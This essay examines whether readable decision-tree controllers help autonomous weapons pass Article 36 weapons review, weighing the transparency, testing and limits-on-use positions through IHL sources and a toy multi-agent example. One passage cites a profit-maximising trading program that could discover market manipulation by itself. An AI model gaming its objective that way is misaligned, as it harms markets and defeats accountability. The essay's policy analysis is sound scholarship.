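# Whether Interpretable Controllers Help Autonomous Weapons Pass Legal Review

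## Legal review, learned controllers and what "interpretable" means

A legal review, or weapons review, is a state's check, before it fields a weapon, on whether international law would forbid the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. This is fairly settled work for a rifle or a shell, because engineers can measure on a test range what it does. It is harder for an autonomous weapon system, which can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator carrying out those steps after a person switches it on, so its behaviour depends partly on what it meets. It is harder still when developers have trained the software by trial and error instead of writing it line by line, because then not even they can read off how it chooses its actions. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that such weapons may misclassify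 targets in unfamiliar conditions, escalate a conflict through unpredictable outputs and obscure who is accountable.

One possible remedy is interpretable machine learning, which builds models a person can read. An interpretable controller might be a small decision tree or a short program used in place of a neural network. Whether that helps a weapon pass legal review depends on what the review requires and on exactly what has become readable.

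### The duty to review

The duty to review new weapons comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether its use would, "in some or all circumstances", break the Protocol or any other international law that binds the state. *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy* (Boulanin, 2015), a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, notes that the duty arguably also applies to states that are not party to the Protocol. The treaty lets each state design its own review procedure, and most states have no procedure.

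Jevglevskaja, in *International Law and Weapons Review*, finds two tests in the article: a state may not use a new capability that is inherently unlawful, nor one that it cannot employ lawfully in at least certain circumstances. A reviewer therefore first asks whether the weapon is unlawful by its nature. Chemical and biological weapons are, because treaties ban them outright, and so is any weapon that inherently causes unnecessary suffering or strikes soldiers and civilians without distinction. If the weapon passes that test, the reviewer asks whether its expected use would be unlawful in some circumstances. Finding such circumstances need not rule the weapon out. As Boulanin points out, the same use may be lawful in one setting and unlawful in another, and the reviewer's finding can then become a condition in the weapon's operating procedures. For example, a reviewer might clear a system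 for the open sea and refuse it for a harbour.

Reviewers examine a weapon's normal or expected use. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose commentary on the Protocol carries much weight with reviewers, does not ask a state to foresee every possible misuse, since people can misuse almost any weapon. This limit is harder to apply to an autonomous weapon because the user may not know the exact target or the moment of attack, so describing its expected use already involves predicting how the machine will behave.

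The second question depends mostly on international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, and particularly on three of its rules. Distinction requires the parties to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, and to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Proportionality forbids an attack if its planners expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Precautions are the feasible steps that attackers must take to spare civilians, such as verifying the target, choosing a less harmful means, and calling off the attack if the facts change.

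In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) infer from such rules that an autonomous weapon is lawful only if people can reliably foresee its effects, limit them as the law requires, and trace them to whoever is responsible. They consider the weapon's use most likely unlawful if nobody can sufficiently foresee how it will operate and what effects it will have. Foreseeability is the first of these requirements that a learned controller makes harder to meet.

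### Four parts of an autonomous weapon

*UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), a digest of studies by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), recommends looking at "systems of systems", in which algorithms work together with sensors, actuators, control interfaces and other components. Public argument tends to treat "the AI" in a weapon as one thing. Distinguishing four parts of the system is enough to show what readability can do.

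Sensing and classification turn raw signals into statements about the world, such as "vehicle, north-east, moving". The controller uses those statements to choose whether to advance, wait, turn back or engage. It operates within limits set by people, which fix the area, the duration, the permitted kinds of target and how the system can be called off. The last part is the weapon itself, the munition with its blast and fragments.

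Making the controller readable leaves the other three parts as they were, and the legal consequences are uneven. Distinction depends mostly on sensing and classification. Anyone can read a controller branch such as "if a civilian is near, hold", but it protects nobody if the sensing part mistakes civilians for soldiers. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) treats image recognition as a separate problem, in which deep neural networks are neither predictable nor explainable and make mistakes that a human never would. Sensors can also mislead a controller that has no faults. In a list of its publications, UNIDIR (2021) describes how harsh and adversarial surroundings spoil the data that autonomous systems collect. It calls the resulting failures "known unknowns" because people can be sure that they will happen but cannot say when or how.

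Proportionality depends on the munition's effects and on a judgement about military advantage, and being able to read the controller does not settle that judgement. Precautions depend more on the controller, because it can choose to wait, turn back or call off the attack, but they depend even more on the limits people set. The ICRC notes that limits on task, place, time and area make the consequences of use more predictable. They do so even when nobody can read the software that operates within them.

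### How a controller learns, alone and in a team

In machine learning a controller goes by the name of policy: a rule that takes what an agent has observed and returns what it does next. Reinforcement learning is a way of finding a good policy by trial and error. A program tries actions in a simulator, receives a number called a reward after each, and shifts towards the actions that led to more reward. It aims for a large total return,

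R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several policies in one environment, where each agent's results depend on the others. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses a standard exercise called Cooperative Navigation, with three simulated agents and three landmarks on a flat plane. The agents succeed if each landmark has an agent and no two agents collide, and an episode ends after 25 steps. At every step, each agent receives its own observation, mostly the relative positions of the landmarks and other agents. Each policy then picks an action, the agents move at the same time, and the next state depends on all three moves.

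Training is difficult because the agents all learn at once, so each agent's environment keeps changing as its partners change their behavior. A common remedy is to pool all the agents' information during training, then have each agent act only on its own observations once trained. The finished team therefore consists of three policies roughly fitted to one another, with no single component that contains the team's plan.

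Each policy is usually a neural network with thousands to millions of adjustable numbers. A decision tree is a much smaller thing, a series of yes-or-no questions about single measurements, with an action at the end of each path (a "leaf"). Milani and colleagues produced such trees from trained networks, and one of their smallest, two questions deep, sends its agent to one of the landmarks. Here is an invented tree of the same size, for an agent that has to reach landmark 1:

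```
Is landmark 1 to the agent's right?
  yes -> Is landmark 1 above the agent?
           yes -> move up
           no  -> move right
  no  -> Is landmark 1 above the agent?
           yes -> move left
           no  -> move down
```

In words, the rule is to move up if the landmark is to the right and above, right if it is to the right but not above, left if it is above but not to the right, and down if it is neither.

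Anyone can work out the agent's path on squared paper, without running an experiment. If the landmark is three squares to the right and two squares up, the agent moves up twice, then right three times, and arrives after five steps. It does not stay there, because no leaf contains the action "stay". Instead, it steps down, left, up and right around a small square, returning to the landmark every fourth step, which a designer might or might not mind.

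A reader can also spot a gap in the tree, because neither question concerns the other agents. For example, a second agent could use the same tree with landmark 2 in place of landmark 1, and start one square to the right of the first agent and one square below it. If landmark 1 is directly to the right of the first agent, and landmark 2 is above and to the right of the second, the first agent moves right, the second moves up, and they collide on the first step, even though both trees work as written. To foresee the collision, a reader needs both trees, both starting points and the rule that agents move simultaneously. With three agents and bigger trees, this soon becomes too much to work out by hand.

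This is a simplified version of a concern raised by Spazian and colleagues, who warn that hidden interactions within an autonomous system, or between it and others in a swarm, can set off unintended feedback loops. Designers tend to treat code they can inspect and alter as a robust safeguard, but the digest adds that UNIDIR's work leaves it unclear how far this prevents hidden interactions in highly autonomous systems. In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), William Boothby, a former deputy director of legal services in the Royal Air Force, raises the problem from a lawyer's perspective. He asks whether a reviewer could explain each of several linked AI systems that contribute to one output and still be unable to explain the whole.

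### Readable, explained, proved

The vocabulary in this field is inconsistent. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a study of transparency in military AI, finds that the word "transparency" alone covers explainability, interpretability, understandability, predictability and reliability, and that people use it in different senses. Two distinctions matter most for legal review.

An intrinsically interpretable controller is one whose structure a person can read and follow. Milani and colleagues give the usual reasons for counting small decision trees as interpretable. A person can contemplate the whole tree at once, understand its parts intuitively, and verify it. These reasons hold only while the tree is small. A tree two questions deep has at most four leaves, and one six questions deep, the largest they allowed, has up to 64. Someone can still follow any single decision in the larger tree by answering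 at most six questions, but few people could hold the whole tree in mind. There is no agreed size at which a tree stops being readable.

A post hoc explanation is an account, produced afterwards, of a model that nobody can read. It may be a diagram, a sentence or even a decision tree. Suppose engineers train a neural network and then fit a tree to its choices. The tree is a post hoc explanation if the network remains the controller and the tree is only included in the file for the reviewer. If the engineers run the tree in place of the network, it is an intrinsically interpretable controller. Milani and colleagues meant their trees to be used as controllers, so they measured how well the trees themselves performed.

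The difference matters a good deal to a lawyer because a tree fitted to a network will usually give different outputs from the network for some inputs. In those cases, a reviewer who approved the tree has not approved what the weapon will actually do.

Being able to read a controller is also different from proving something about it. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated range. For example, we can prove that the agent never moves left while its landmark is to the right, whatever its position, because the "yes" side of the tree above has only two leaves, "up" and "right". We can't prove that the agents never collide, because the example with two agents is a counterexample.

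Proving something about a controller is different from being able to read it. Software can sometimes prove that a neural network's output stays within certain bounds, though nobody can say why the network computes what it does. A decision tree may be easy to read and still come with no proof of anything that matters, because somebody must first state the property in terms the controller works with. To prove that a controller never engages a civilian, for example, somebody must define "civilian" in terms of the sensing component's outputs, and the proof then applies to those outputs rather than to actual people.

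### Predictable and understandable

UNIDIR drew a related distinction, between predictability and understandability, in a 2020 study by Arthur Holland Michel, *The Black Box, Unlocked*. In its announcement of the study, *Mystery Machines* (2020), UNIDIR complained that despite years of debate it was still unclear what "predictable" and "understandable" mean for an intelligent system. In the institute's short version, predictability means that "AI should do what we expect it to do", and understandability means that it should do so for reasons people can grasp.

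*Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) defines predictability as the degree to which one can answer the question of what an AI system will do. By this definition, a system that always fails in fog is predictable in fog. The ICRC distinguishes predictability from reliability, which measures how often a system fails but not what it will do in a given circumstance.

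Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, compares advanced AI systems to animals in combat roles, since a handler can predict what a dog will do without fully understanding why. Wood makes the same point about simpler autonomous weapons already in service. On this view, soldiers know enough to use such a weapon lawfully if they know when it works and when it does not, even if they cannot explain its targeting.

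Such knowledge rests on a record of past behaviour, which is a good guide only while conditions stay similar. Boothby raises this doubt about test results. A system may have reached the right answers in its tests for the wrong reasons, and the same logic may later produce disastrous ones. A handler has worked with the dog for years in roughly the conditions that matter, but whoever fields a new learned controller often lacks that experience with it.

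Conversely, a controller can be understood without being predictable. The four-leaf tree is an example when it operates alongside other agents. A reader who understands the tree completely still cannot say which square the agent will occupy at step ten without knowing where it starts and where the landmark lies. Predicting whether it will have hit anything by then also requires knowing what its partners do. The ICRC distinguishes predictability in a narrow sense, which is knowledge of the process by which a system carries out its task, from predictability in a broad sense, which is knowledge of the outcome. Learned software adds unpredictability in the narrow sense, which a readable controller can remove. Every autonomous weapon remains somewhat unpredictable in the broad sense, because its surroundings trigger what it does.

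Spazian and colleagues stress that neither property can be measured once and treated as fixed, because how well people can anticipate a system depends on their capacity to understand it and on the environment in which it works.

### Readable for whom

If understanding depends on the person, so does the value of a readable controller. Zhou and Danks argue in *Different "Intelligibility" for Different Folks* that different individuals and uses call for different types of intelligibility. Three people matter most for an autonomous weapon, and whether a readable controller helps is a different question for each.

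Legal reviewers assess a weapon before it reaches the field, and they have time, documents and test results to work with. According to Spazian and colleagues, the review of an autonomous weapon would have to anticipate its performance in the intended environment, model how it could fail and with what effects, check that the test conditions resemble the real ones, and judge whether the people involved could anticipate problems or respond to them. A readable decision tree directly helps reviewers model failures but hardly helps them check whether the test conditions were realistic.

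The person who must predict a weapon's effects may be an engineer or a legal adviser at a planning desk. Their forecast has to cover all four parts of the weapon, the other agents and the surroundings, so the controller is one input among several. Whether a readable controller helps them, and how much uncertainty it removes, are empirical questions, and the answers may well differ between one agent and a team.

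A commander or operator may have only minutes or seconds to act. According to the ICRC, a supervisor needs awareness of the situation, enough time, and a mechanism such as a communication link in order to intervene. A readable controller might improve awareness, but it doesn't provide the time or the link. Wood suspects that explanations help designers and troubleshooters far more than the people who deploy a system, and that they may even do harm in deployment by giving users the impression that a system they can explain is unlikely to go wrong.

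## Three answers: require transparency, rely on testing, or limit use

Writers on autonomous weapons disagree about what a state should have to show before it fields one. Some want proof that people can understand how the weapon works. Others would accept a good enough record in testing, as armies do for dogs and missiles. A third group thinks the weapon's inner workings get too much attention, and that the law should mainly restrict where, when and against what targets people may activate it. These views overlap, and the ICRC argues for both transparency and restrictions on use. But an interpretable controller is much more useful to someone who demands understanding than to someone who relies on testing or limits on use.

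### Transparency as a condition of lawful use

Kwik and Van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*, argue that a weapon can be unlawful because nobody understands it. They call software opaque when people can see what goes in and what comes out but cannot follow how one leads to the other. IHL has no rule against opaque software, so their argument is indirect:

1. IHL requires people to foresee what a weapon will do before they use it, and to find out what went wrong if its use breaks the law.
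2. With a fully opaque weapon, these duties become difficult or impossible to carry out.
3. A state may not use a weapon if doing so stops it from meeting its duties.
4. A state therefore may not use a fully opaque weapon, although no treaty says so.

*Algorithmic fog of war* states its conclusion cautiously, as something one could argue, and the word "fully" narrows it. Opacity comes in degrees, and engineers can still roughly rank the inputs of some opaque models by importance. The paper's argument is mainly about the opacity of a whole system, so readable controllers alone may not satisfy it.

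Kwik and Van Engers think military incentives push states towards opaque software anyway. Armies automate weapons partly for speed and partly so that the weapons can keep operating when the enemy jams their link to the operator. Both advantages matter most in crowded, changing and hostile places, such as a city under enemy control, where a weapon encounters friendly forces, enemy forces and civilians at once. Programmers cannot write rules for everything that may happen there, so they turn to machine learning. In 2021 most autonomous systems still worked in controlled settings. Israel's Guardium ground vehicle, for instance, operated autonomously only along the border with Gaza, which was well mapped and changed little.

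During development, engineers and reviewers have to establish that the weapon is not indiscriminate, which means among other things that its users can direct it at a particular military target. They can measure this for a conventional weapon, for example by plotting a rocket's scatter on a map. The Yugoslav war crimes tribunal regarded the M-87 Orkan rocket as indiscriminate because its users could not direct it at specific targets in Zagreb. Software that recognises targets is harder to assess, since its inputs in war may differ from those in training, and nobody can list every situation in which it might fail. Kwik and Van Engers adopt a demanding standard, under which a weapon is unlawful if there is more than a remote possibility that it will behave unforeseeably.

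They also compare testing to an exam. Examiners ask students to explain their answers because a right answer can hide a misunderstanding. Developers who can follow how a program reaches its outputs can likewise find hidden flaws and fix them, or at least set conditions of use that account for them.

Before an attack, the task passes to the commander. The proportionality rule covers harm that an attack "may be expected to cause", so the commander has to forecast that harm. For a shell, the forecast depends on factors such as wind, visibility and distance. For a weapon with a learned controller, it also depends on how many other agents are nearby, whether they are friendly, hostile or neither, and what countermeasures the enemy may try. A slight change in any of these could alter how the weapon performs.

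Kwik and Van Engers think it is probably enough for the commander to know how inputs affect behaviour, provided that the developers have looked for weaknesses and passed on what they found. They do not expect the commander to study the software, because there is no time for that when lives are at stake. As a warning, they cite the Patriot, an American air-defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the Iraq war. Later analysis traced part of the failure to the design phase, when too little effort went into finding the system's weaknesses, so the operators never learned of them.

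After a violation, the state must find the cause, prevent a repetition and, for the gravest breaches, put people on trial. If the state can't find the fault, it can't remove it from other weapons that run the same software. Trials are harder still, because the International Criminal Court requires that a defendant knew the violation would occur in the ordinary course of events. Kwik and Van Engers draw a comparison with a finance case in which an American court held a trader named Coscia responsible for a program that placed false orders to manipulate a market. The court relied heavily on testimony that Coscia had asked for that feature. A trader who told a learning program only to maximise profit, and whose program discovered the same trick by itself, might well go free. Similarly, a commander who has no idea how a weapon works could be safer in court than one who does.

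A readable controller is very useful at this last stage. With a decision tree and a log of its inputs, an investigator can trace the branch that led to a strike and determine whether the fault lay in the tree or in the sensor data. This requires the log to survive, which it may not if the weapon destroys itself on impact.

Kwik and Van Engers accept that transparency has drawbacks. Developers may have to freeze the software after training and give up random variation, which makes a weapon's behaviour harder for an enemy to exploit. They may also lose performance, which complicates the argument for transparency because a more accurate weapon could spare more civilians. The 2021 article does not settle how to balance the two. Kwik and Van Engers returned to the question in *Performance or Explainability?* (2023), which, according to the Asser Institute (2024), draws a general guideline for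 decision-makers from existing principles of IHL.

The ICRC reaches a similar conclusion from the law on weapons themselves, which already forbids any weapon that users cannot reliably direct at specific military objectives or whose effects they cannot limit. In its 2026 position paper, the ICRC argues that an autonomous weapon can fall into this class if its functioning is opaque, for example when machine learning lets that functioning change after activation. The user then cannot understand, predict or explain what the weapon does and so lacks control over its effects, which may make the weapon indiscriminate by nature.

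The ICRC wants a treaty that says this expressly. Its earlier recommended wording (ICRC, 2022) would prohibit weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The 2026 paper refers to a weapon's "functioning and effects", and the addition of "functioning" matters for readable controllers. If a neural network controls a weapon that defends a ship on the open sea, people may be able to predict the weapon's effects very well but not explain how it functions. Neither wording makes clear whether the ban would cover a weapon that fails only on explanation, or how much understanding would be sufficient.

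Salmanowitz (2018) made an early and hopeful case for transparency in *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, when the US military research agency DARPA was about to assess the first phase of its Explainable AI programme. Salmanowitz conceded that explanations would not improve a weapon's ability to tell civilians from combatants, but argued that they would show testers the limits of that ability by revealing which stimuli the system had recognised, which cues it prioritised and how it dealt with new ones. Lawyers could then argue about whether the weapon's decisions were accurate enough, instead of whether anyone could predict them. Engineers might even program a weapon to attack only if its own explanation met certain criteria. Salmanowitz said that all this depended on the research succeeding.

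These explanations included visual displays that mark the decisive parts of an image. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin criticized such explanations in her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Wood repeats her best-known example, a photograph of a dog with two heatmaps. One shows the points the system used as evidence for a Siberian husky, and the other shows the points it used as evidence for a transverse flute. The two maps look very similar. Someone who saw only the husky map would probably conclude that the system had used the right parts of the image for the right reasons.

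Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions in general should use models that people can understand without a post hoc explanation. An explanation that disagrees with the black box on some inputs misleads people about those inputs, and if it agreed on every input, engineers could use it in place of the black box.

Rudin also denies that such models must be less accurate, at least where the inputs are meaningful measurements, such as the entries in a criminal record. Kwik and Van Engers, by contrast, tell states to accept some loss of performance as inevitable. Rudin's claim applies fairly well to a weapon's controller, whose inputs are statements like "vehicle, north-east, moving", but much less well to the sensing part, which starts from raw signals.

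### Trust based on a record

For decades, armies have used weapons that pick their own targets, and hardly any of these weapons provide explanations for their targeting. Wood's examples include anti-radiation missiles, which home in on the radio emissions of radar stations and jammers; anti-tank munitions that detect heavy vehicles by sound, ground vibration or radar; and close-in missile-defence weapons, which assess threats mainly by speed and heading. Most of these contain no AI, so Wood considers explainability moot for them.

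Wood then discusses weapons that do contain AI. In many of them, the AI is simple enough to be transparent already. In others, it is opaque but is used where mistakes are unlikely. In DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, for example, AI pilots competed against humans in close-range air combat and reliably outperformed them in several areas. Nobody could fully explain the AI's choices, but there are few chances to mistake a civilian for a target in a fight between jets.

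A defender of transparency can accept all this and draw the opposite conclusion. The older weapons built their record on rules that engineers wrote, and a rule about speed and heading is short enough for a person to follow. In that respect they are closer to the four-leaf decision tree than to a neural network. Their history shows that armies can trust a weapon that gives no explanation of its actions, but it is much weaker evidence about weapons whose actions nobody can explain.

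The hard cases are opaque weapons that operate near civilians. Wood argues that for these we should ask what the system will do if it meets a given thing, rather than exactly what it will do on a mission. In the UNIDIR study on predictability, Arthur Holland Michel imagined a drone that maps a network of tunnels. Its operators can't know in advance exactly what it will do because they can't know what it will find. Wood replies that the same is true of a soldier sent into the tunnels, and of the simplest program in which each input has one fixed output. Wood expects long training and testing against varied and deliberately difficult situations to show how the system will respond, without anyone reading the software.

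The comparison with soldiers is an old one in this debate. *Beyond the Ban* compares how well autonomous weapons and human soldiers can comply with IHL. It describes a camp of "techno-optimists" who believe that the machines will eventually comply and could make armed conflict less violent. The comparison suits Wood's purpose because, as Wood says, humans are also opaque, even to themselves.

Wood puts more weight on animals. Wood can tell apart six kinds of sniffing by the family dog, Buddy, including a general search for something to eat and a hunt for food that the dog knows is there. Each kind calls for a different response, and when Buddy is hunting for food he knows is there, he has to go on the leash at once. Wood could write all this down for a stranger, but it would not help much, because a stranger who read that one kind of sniffing is faster and more frantic would not know what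 it is faster than. An animal psychologist who can explain dogs in general would also predict Buddy's behavior less well than the person who walks him.

Wood concludes from this that each opaque weapon, or small group of linked weapons, needs a dedicated handler, preferably one who has trained alongside it. A good test score is therefore not enough, because the weapon also needs a record and a person who knows that record first hand. Wood assumes that the state acts in good faith and carries out a legal review, that the developers would rather the weapon miss a real target than hit a wrong one, and that the software does not keep learning in the field. A state that cuts corners on testing therefore cannot use the comparison with dogs to justify its weapon.

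Wood also thinks explanations will help little during an operation. If no human is supervising the weapon, nobody is there to read them. An explanation written beforehand would have to cover every angle of approach, temperature and kind of light, so it would be either too long to use or incomplete. If someone is supervising, a short explanation may leave out the factor that is about to cause a mistake, and a full one may take longer to read than the supervisor has.

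These objections are stronger against post hoc explanations than against readable controllers. A small decision tree shows what the controller will do for every combination of its inputs, and the tree for landmark 1 needs only four lines. A reviewer can study it months before anyone switches the weapon on. Wood's angles and temperatures still matter, but they affect the sensing part, which turns them into the controller's inputs.

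The law gives the testing view some support. *Algorithmic fog of war* acknowledges that IHL does not require perfect accuracy, since no weapon has ever had it. Lawyers can judge a weapon's reliability on its overall performance, so an isolated malfunction does not rule it out. If they judge artillery this way, it is hard to see why they should reject a neural network that tests show to be more accurate. Kwik and Van Engers answer that there is no agreement on how reliable an opaque weapon would have to be, given that a rare, unexpected scenario could always produce the wrong result.

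The main reply to Wood is that a record covers only the conditions in which it was made. Wood concedes much of this, accepting that training cannot include every scenario, angle and kind of weather, and that a system acting on incomplete information can still surprise us. Wood does not think this makes the system unpredictable in a troubling sense, because a well-trained dog can surprise its handler too.

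But the handler knows more than the dog's own record. People have long experience with dogs and know roughly what frightens or distracts them, so a handler can make a reasonable guess about how a dog will behave in a situation it has never met. Soldiers understand one another better still. Image recognition makes mistakes that a human never would, as the ICRC has warned, so its users have no comparable knowledge to guess from. The analogy is therefore weaker outside the tested conditions, which is where people would most like to use it.

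A machine's record is better than an animal's in one respect. If a hundred weapons run identical frozen software, tests on one are evidence about the other ninety-nine, whereas a good report on one soldier is little evidence about the next. But all hundred also share any fault that the tests missed, and part of the old record stops applying whenever developers retrain the software. For a team of learned agents, the record applies to the team as a whole. If engineers replace one of three controllers, the other two must work with a partner they never trained with, and even many successful trials with the old partner may not mean very much.

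### Limits on targets, time and place

A commander who fires a rifle or a guided missile at a chosen target has to judge one attack. With an autonomous weapon, the commander does not choose the specific target or the exact moment of the strike. According to the ICRC, the commander must therefore be satisfied that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, throughout the area and period in which it is active. The assessment has to allow for any reasonably foreseeable change between activation and strike. The ICRC concludes that nobody can make such an assessment unless strict limits reduce the number of possible outcomes.

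Here the ICRC's reasoning turns from transparency to limits on use. Understanding the controller better helps a commander say what the weapon would do in each situation, but it doesn't reduce the number of situations, whereas limits on use do. The ICRC would restrict the types of target, the duration, the scale and the geographical area of an operation, and it would allow autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. It would also require effective human supervision, with the means to intervene and switch the weapon off.

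Limiting a weapon to warships means its software does not have to assess how an object is being used or whether a person may be attacked. Warships and military radars are military objectives by their nature, so a weapon that recognises one correctly has usually identified a lawful target. A house or a lorry becomes a military objective only through its use or intended use, which depends on context that a general target profile handles badly. People are harder still to assess, because their legal status can change quickly before a strike, for example when a soldier surrenders.

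A rough calculation shows how much limits can achieve. Suppose that civilian vehicles resembling the target come within the weapon's reach at a rate of λ per square kilometre per hour, and that the weapon wrongly attacks a proportion p of them. If it operates over an area A for a time T, the number of wrongful attacks to expect is

N = p × λ × A × T

If p is 5 per cent and λ is 0.06, both invented figures, the weapon would meet 144 such vehicles over 100 square kilometres in 24 hours and wrongly attack about seven. Over one square kilometre for ten minutes, it would meet one about once in 100 uses and make a wrongful attack about once in 2,000. Improving the weapon's recognition enough to cut p to 1 per cent would be a considerable technical achievement, but we would still expect one or two wrongful attacks over the large area and the full day. Loading the weapon with only two munitions would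 cap the number at two, however badly the software performed.

The formula assumes that civilians are spread evenly, which is unrealistic. Ten minutes over a market square could easily be worse than a day over a desert. This is presumably why the ICRC wants to exclude places where civilians are present, as well as limit size and duration. In the formula, excluding those places means bringing λ close to zero.

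The ICRC can point to existing practice. In the first edition of the position paper, from October 2025, it reports that militaries generally use autonomous weapons only against targets such as incoming missiles, radars and warships. Most operate where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. Many are fixed in place, and a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time. Landmines, which fit the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, are the main exception. Armies used them with far fewer restrictions, the humanitarian consequences were unacceptable, and states responded with treaties that prohibit or restrict them.

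The ICRC worries that the present restraint will not last, citing the development of swarms, the integration of AI into targeting and a widening range of targets and situations. It also sees a precedent in civilian engineering. The ICRC (2019) noted that safety standards for industrial robots, aircraft autopilots and self-driving cars require both predictable, reliable performance and human supervision, a way to switch the machine off and constraints on how it operates.

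Limiting use also has weaknesses. Kwik and Van Engers say armies want autonomy for crowded, hostile places and for times when the enemy has cut communications. If they are right, a rule that requires constant supervision and the absence of civilians forbids the uses armies most want. States may agree to such a rule and then interpret it loosely.

Software also has to enforce many of the limits, which makes readability useful again. A reviewer can check a short program that blocks firing outside a set area far more easily than a network's learned tendency to stay inside it. But engineers can put that program outside the network and let it override the network. The limit is then readable while the learned controller can remain as opaque as before, so this arrangement provides much less transparency than Kwik and Van Engers or Rudin would want.

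Someone must also set the limits. The simplest course would be to leave this to each state's own legal review, as some governments have suggested. Article 36, a British campaign group that shares its name with the treaty provision, argued against this in a 2016 briefing paper for the UN talks. Only states considering a weapon would review it. They need not publish the result or even disclose the review, and no international body oversees the reviews. At the time, fewer than thirty states were known to have a review process. The group found no evidence that national reviews had ever prevented the adoption of a problematic weapon, but the reviews are mostly secret, so a weapon dropped after a bad review might leave no public trace.

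The group's deeper objection is that reviewers examine one weapon at a time, often narrowly, against existing rules, while autonomous weapons bring a general shift in human control over force. International law has no agreed rule on how much control is enough, so reviewers in different countries would reach different answers, and each approval could become a precedent for the next. Known review teams also consist largely of lawyers, who may lack the expertise to assess a complex technical system. Article 36 wanted states to agree on the boundaries together and prohibit systems that operate without meaningful human control over individual attacks. It still thought reviews were worth improving, and suggested borrowing from the regulation of medicines, pesticides and nuclear power, where independent bodies help enforce the rules and new evidence of harm can reopen a case.

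Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* welcomes the ICRC's call for new law as a significant development, partly because the proposal combines prohibitions on unpredictable and anti-personnel systems with regulation of the design and use of other autonomous weapons.

Ten years after the briefing paper, Kwik (2026), a lawyer from the transparency camp, described a similar difficulty in applying abstract norms to technically complicated systems in *Risks to IHL Compliance*, a presentation in Brussels. Reviewers don't know which technical, operational and institutional factors to consider, so they overlook some and decide badly. Developers receive abstract principles, often without the legal training to turn them into specifications, and may build features that do not comply. A readable controller would not solve this by itself, because reviewers who can follow every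 branch of a decision tree still have to know which branches are legally relevant.

Mitt Regan, a professor of jurisprudence at Georgetown, thinks that judging a weapon together with its limits is still too narrow. In the Lieber Institute's *Military AI as Sociotechnical Systems* (2025), Regan treats a weapon as one element in a sociotechnical system, a set of people, machines and institutions that work together towards a goal. Changing one element alone may achieve nothing, or make matters worse, because the others respond to it. Regan wrote the essay partly in response to AI that recommends targets to humans, which falls outside most definitions of an autonomous weapon. A person makes the final decision, but pressure to strike many targets quickly may leave little time to question the machine's recommendations.

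Regan's main example is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's equipment correctly indicated that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian signal. Crew members, who were also in a gunfight with small boats, reported that it was descending and sending a military signal. The official investigation blamed human error under stress. Later research found that the display's design also contributed. It showed the aircraft's altitude but not how fast the altitude was changing, so operators had to work that out in their heads from readings taken at different times. A systems engineer had suggested adding the rate of change, but the designers had not added it.

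Wood uses the same disaster to argue that explainability is irrelevant, because the failure lay in how people and machines worked together and how units communicated. That seems right about the ship's software. A supporter of transparency could reply that the crew lacked a simple piece of information that the machine could have given them. But that information was one more number on a screen, and the crew could not have learned it by reading the software.

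Regan's *It Takes a System* (2026), which Legal Theory Blog summarises in *Regan on AI-Enabled Weapons and the Law of War* (2026), extends the argument. It follows an AI-enabled weapon from the first discussion of whether to develop it through research, procurement, testing, training, legal review, command, use in the field and post-deployment review. At each stage, people have opportunities and obligations to build legal and ethical constraints into how the weapon operates. Compliance with IHL then depends on how the whole system functions, and only partly on who or what carried out the last step of an attack. On this account, legal review is one stage among many, and the controller is one component of the weapon under review.

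The campaign group Article 36 wants an international rule that forbids certain weapons, whereas Regan wants closer attention to how people and machines combine at every stage. Failing Regan's test is also harder to define. A reviewer can refuse a weapon, or clear it on conditions, but cannot so easily refuse a training course, a display and a chain of command taken together. Regan suggests that accountability can be spread over the many people involved. This may reassure those who fear that nobody will be responsible, but others will suspect that spreading accountability so widely makes it hard to hold anyone responsible.

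### Where the three answers part

People disagree partly about moral questions, such as how much risk to civilians a more effective weapon can justify. But much of the disagreement is about facts, and answering six questions would do the most to resolve that part.

- What do national weapons reviews examine? If reviewers already approve learned software on its test results, then Kwik and Van Engers are asking states to change their practice, and if reviewers demand an account of how the software works, Wood is.
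- What have states agreed in the UN expert talks? The ICRC's wording could make explanation a legal requirement in its own right, while a text about prediction and limits would leave engineers free to use opaque controllers.
- Can engineers build readable controllers for several agents that act together, and how much performance do they lose? Rudin's argument suggests that the loss need not be large, and Kwik and Van Engers expect to pay something.
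- How much can people predict from a readable controller that they could not learn from tests? Wood's position weakens if reading exposes failures that a long test programme would miss.
- Do supervisors make better decisions about a weapon when they can read its controller? Wood expects little benefit in the field and possibly some harm, and Salmanowitz expected supervisors to catch mistakes earlier.
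- Does any advantage survive an enemy who interferes? An enemy can create conditions that no test included, which hurts the case for relying on a record, but an enemy who obtains a readable controller can read it too.

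## What national weapons reviews examine

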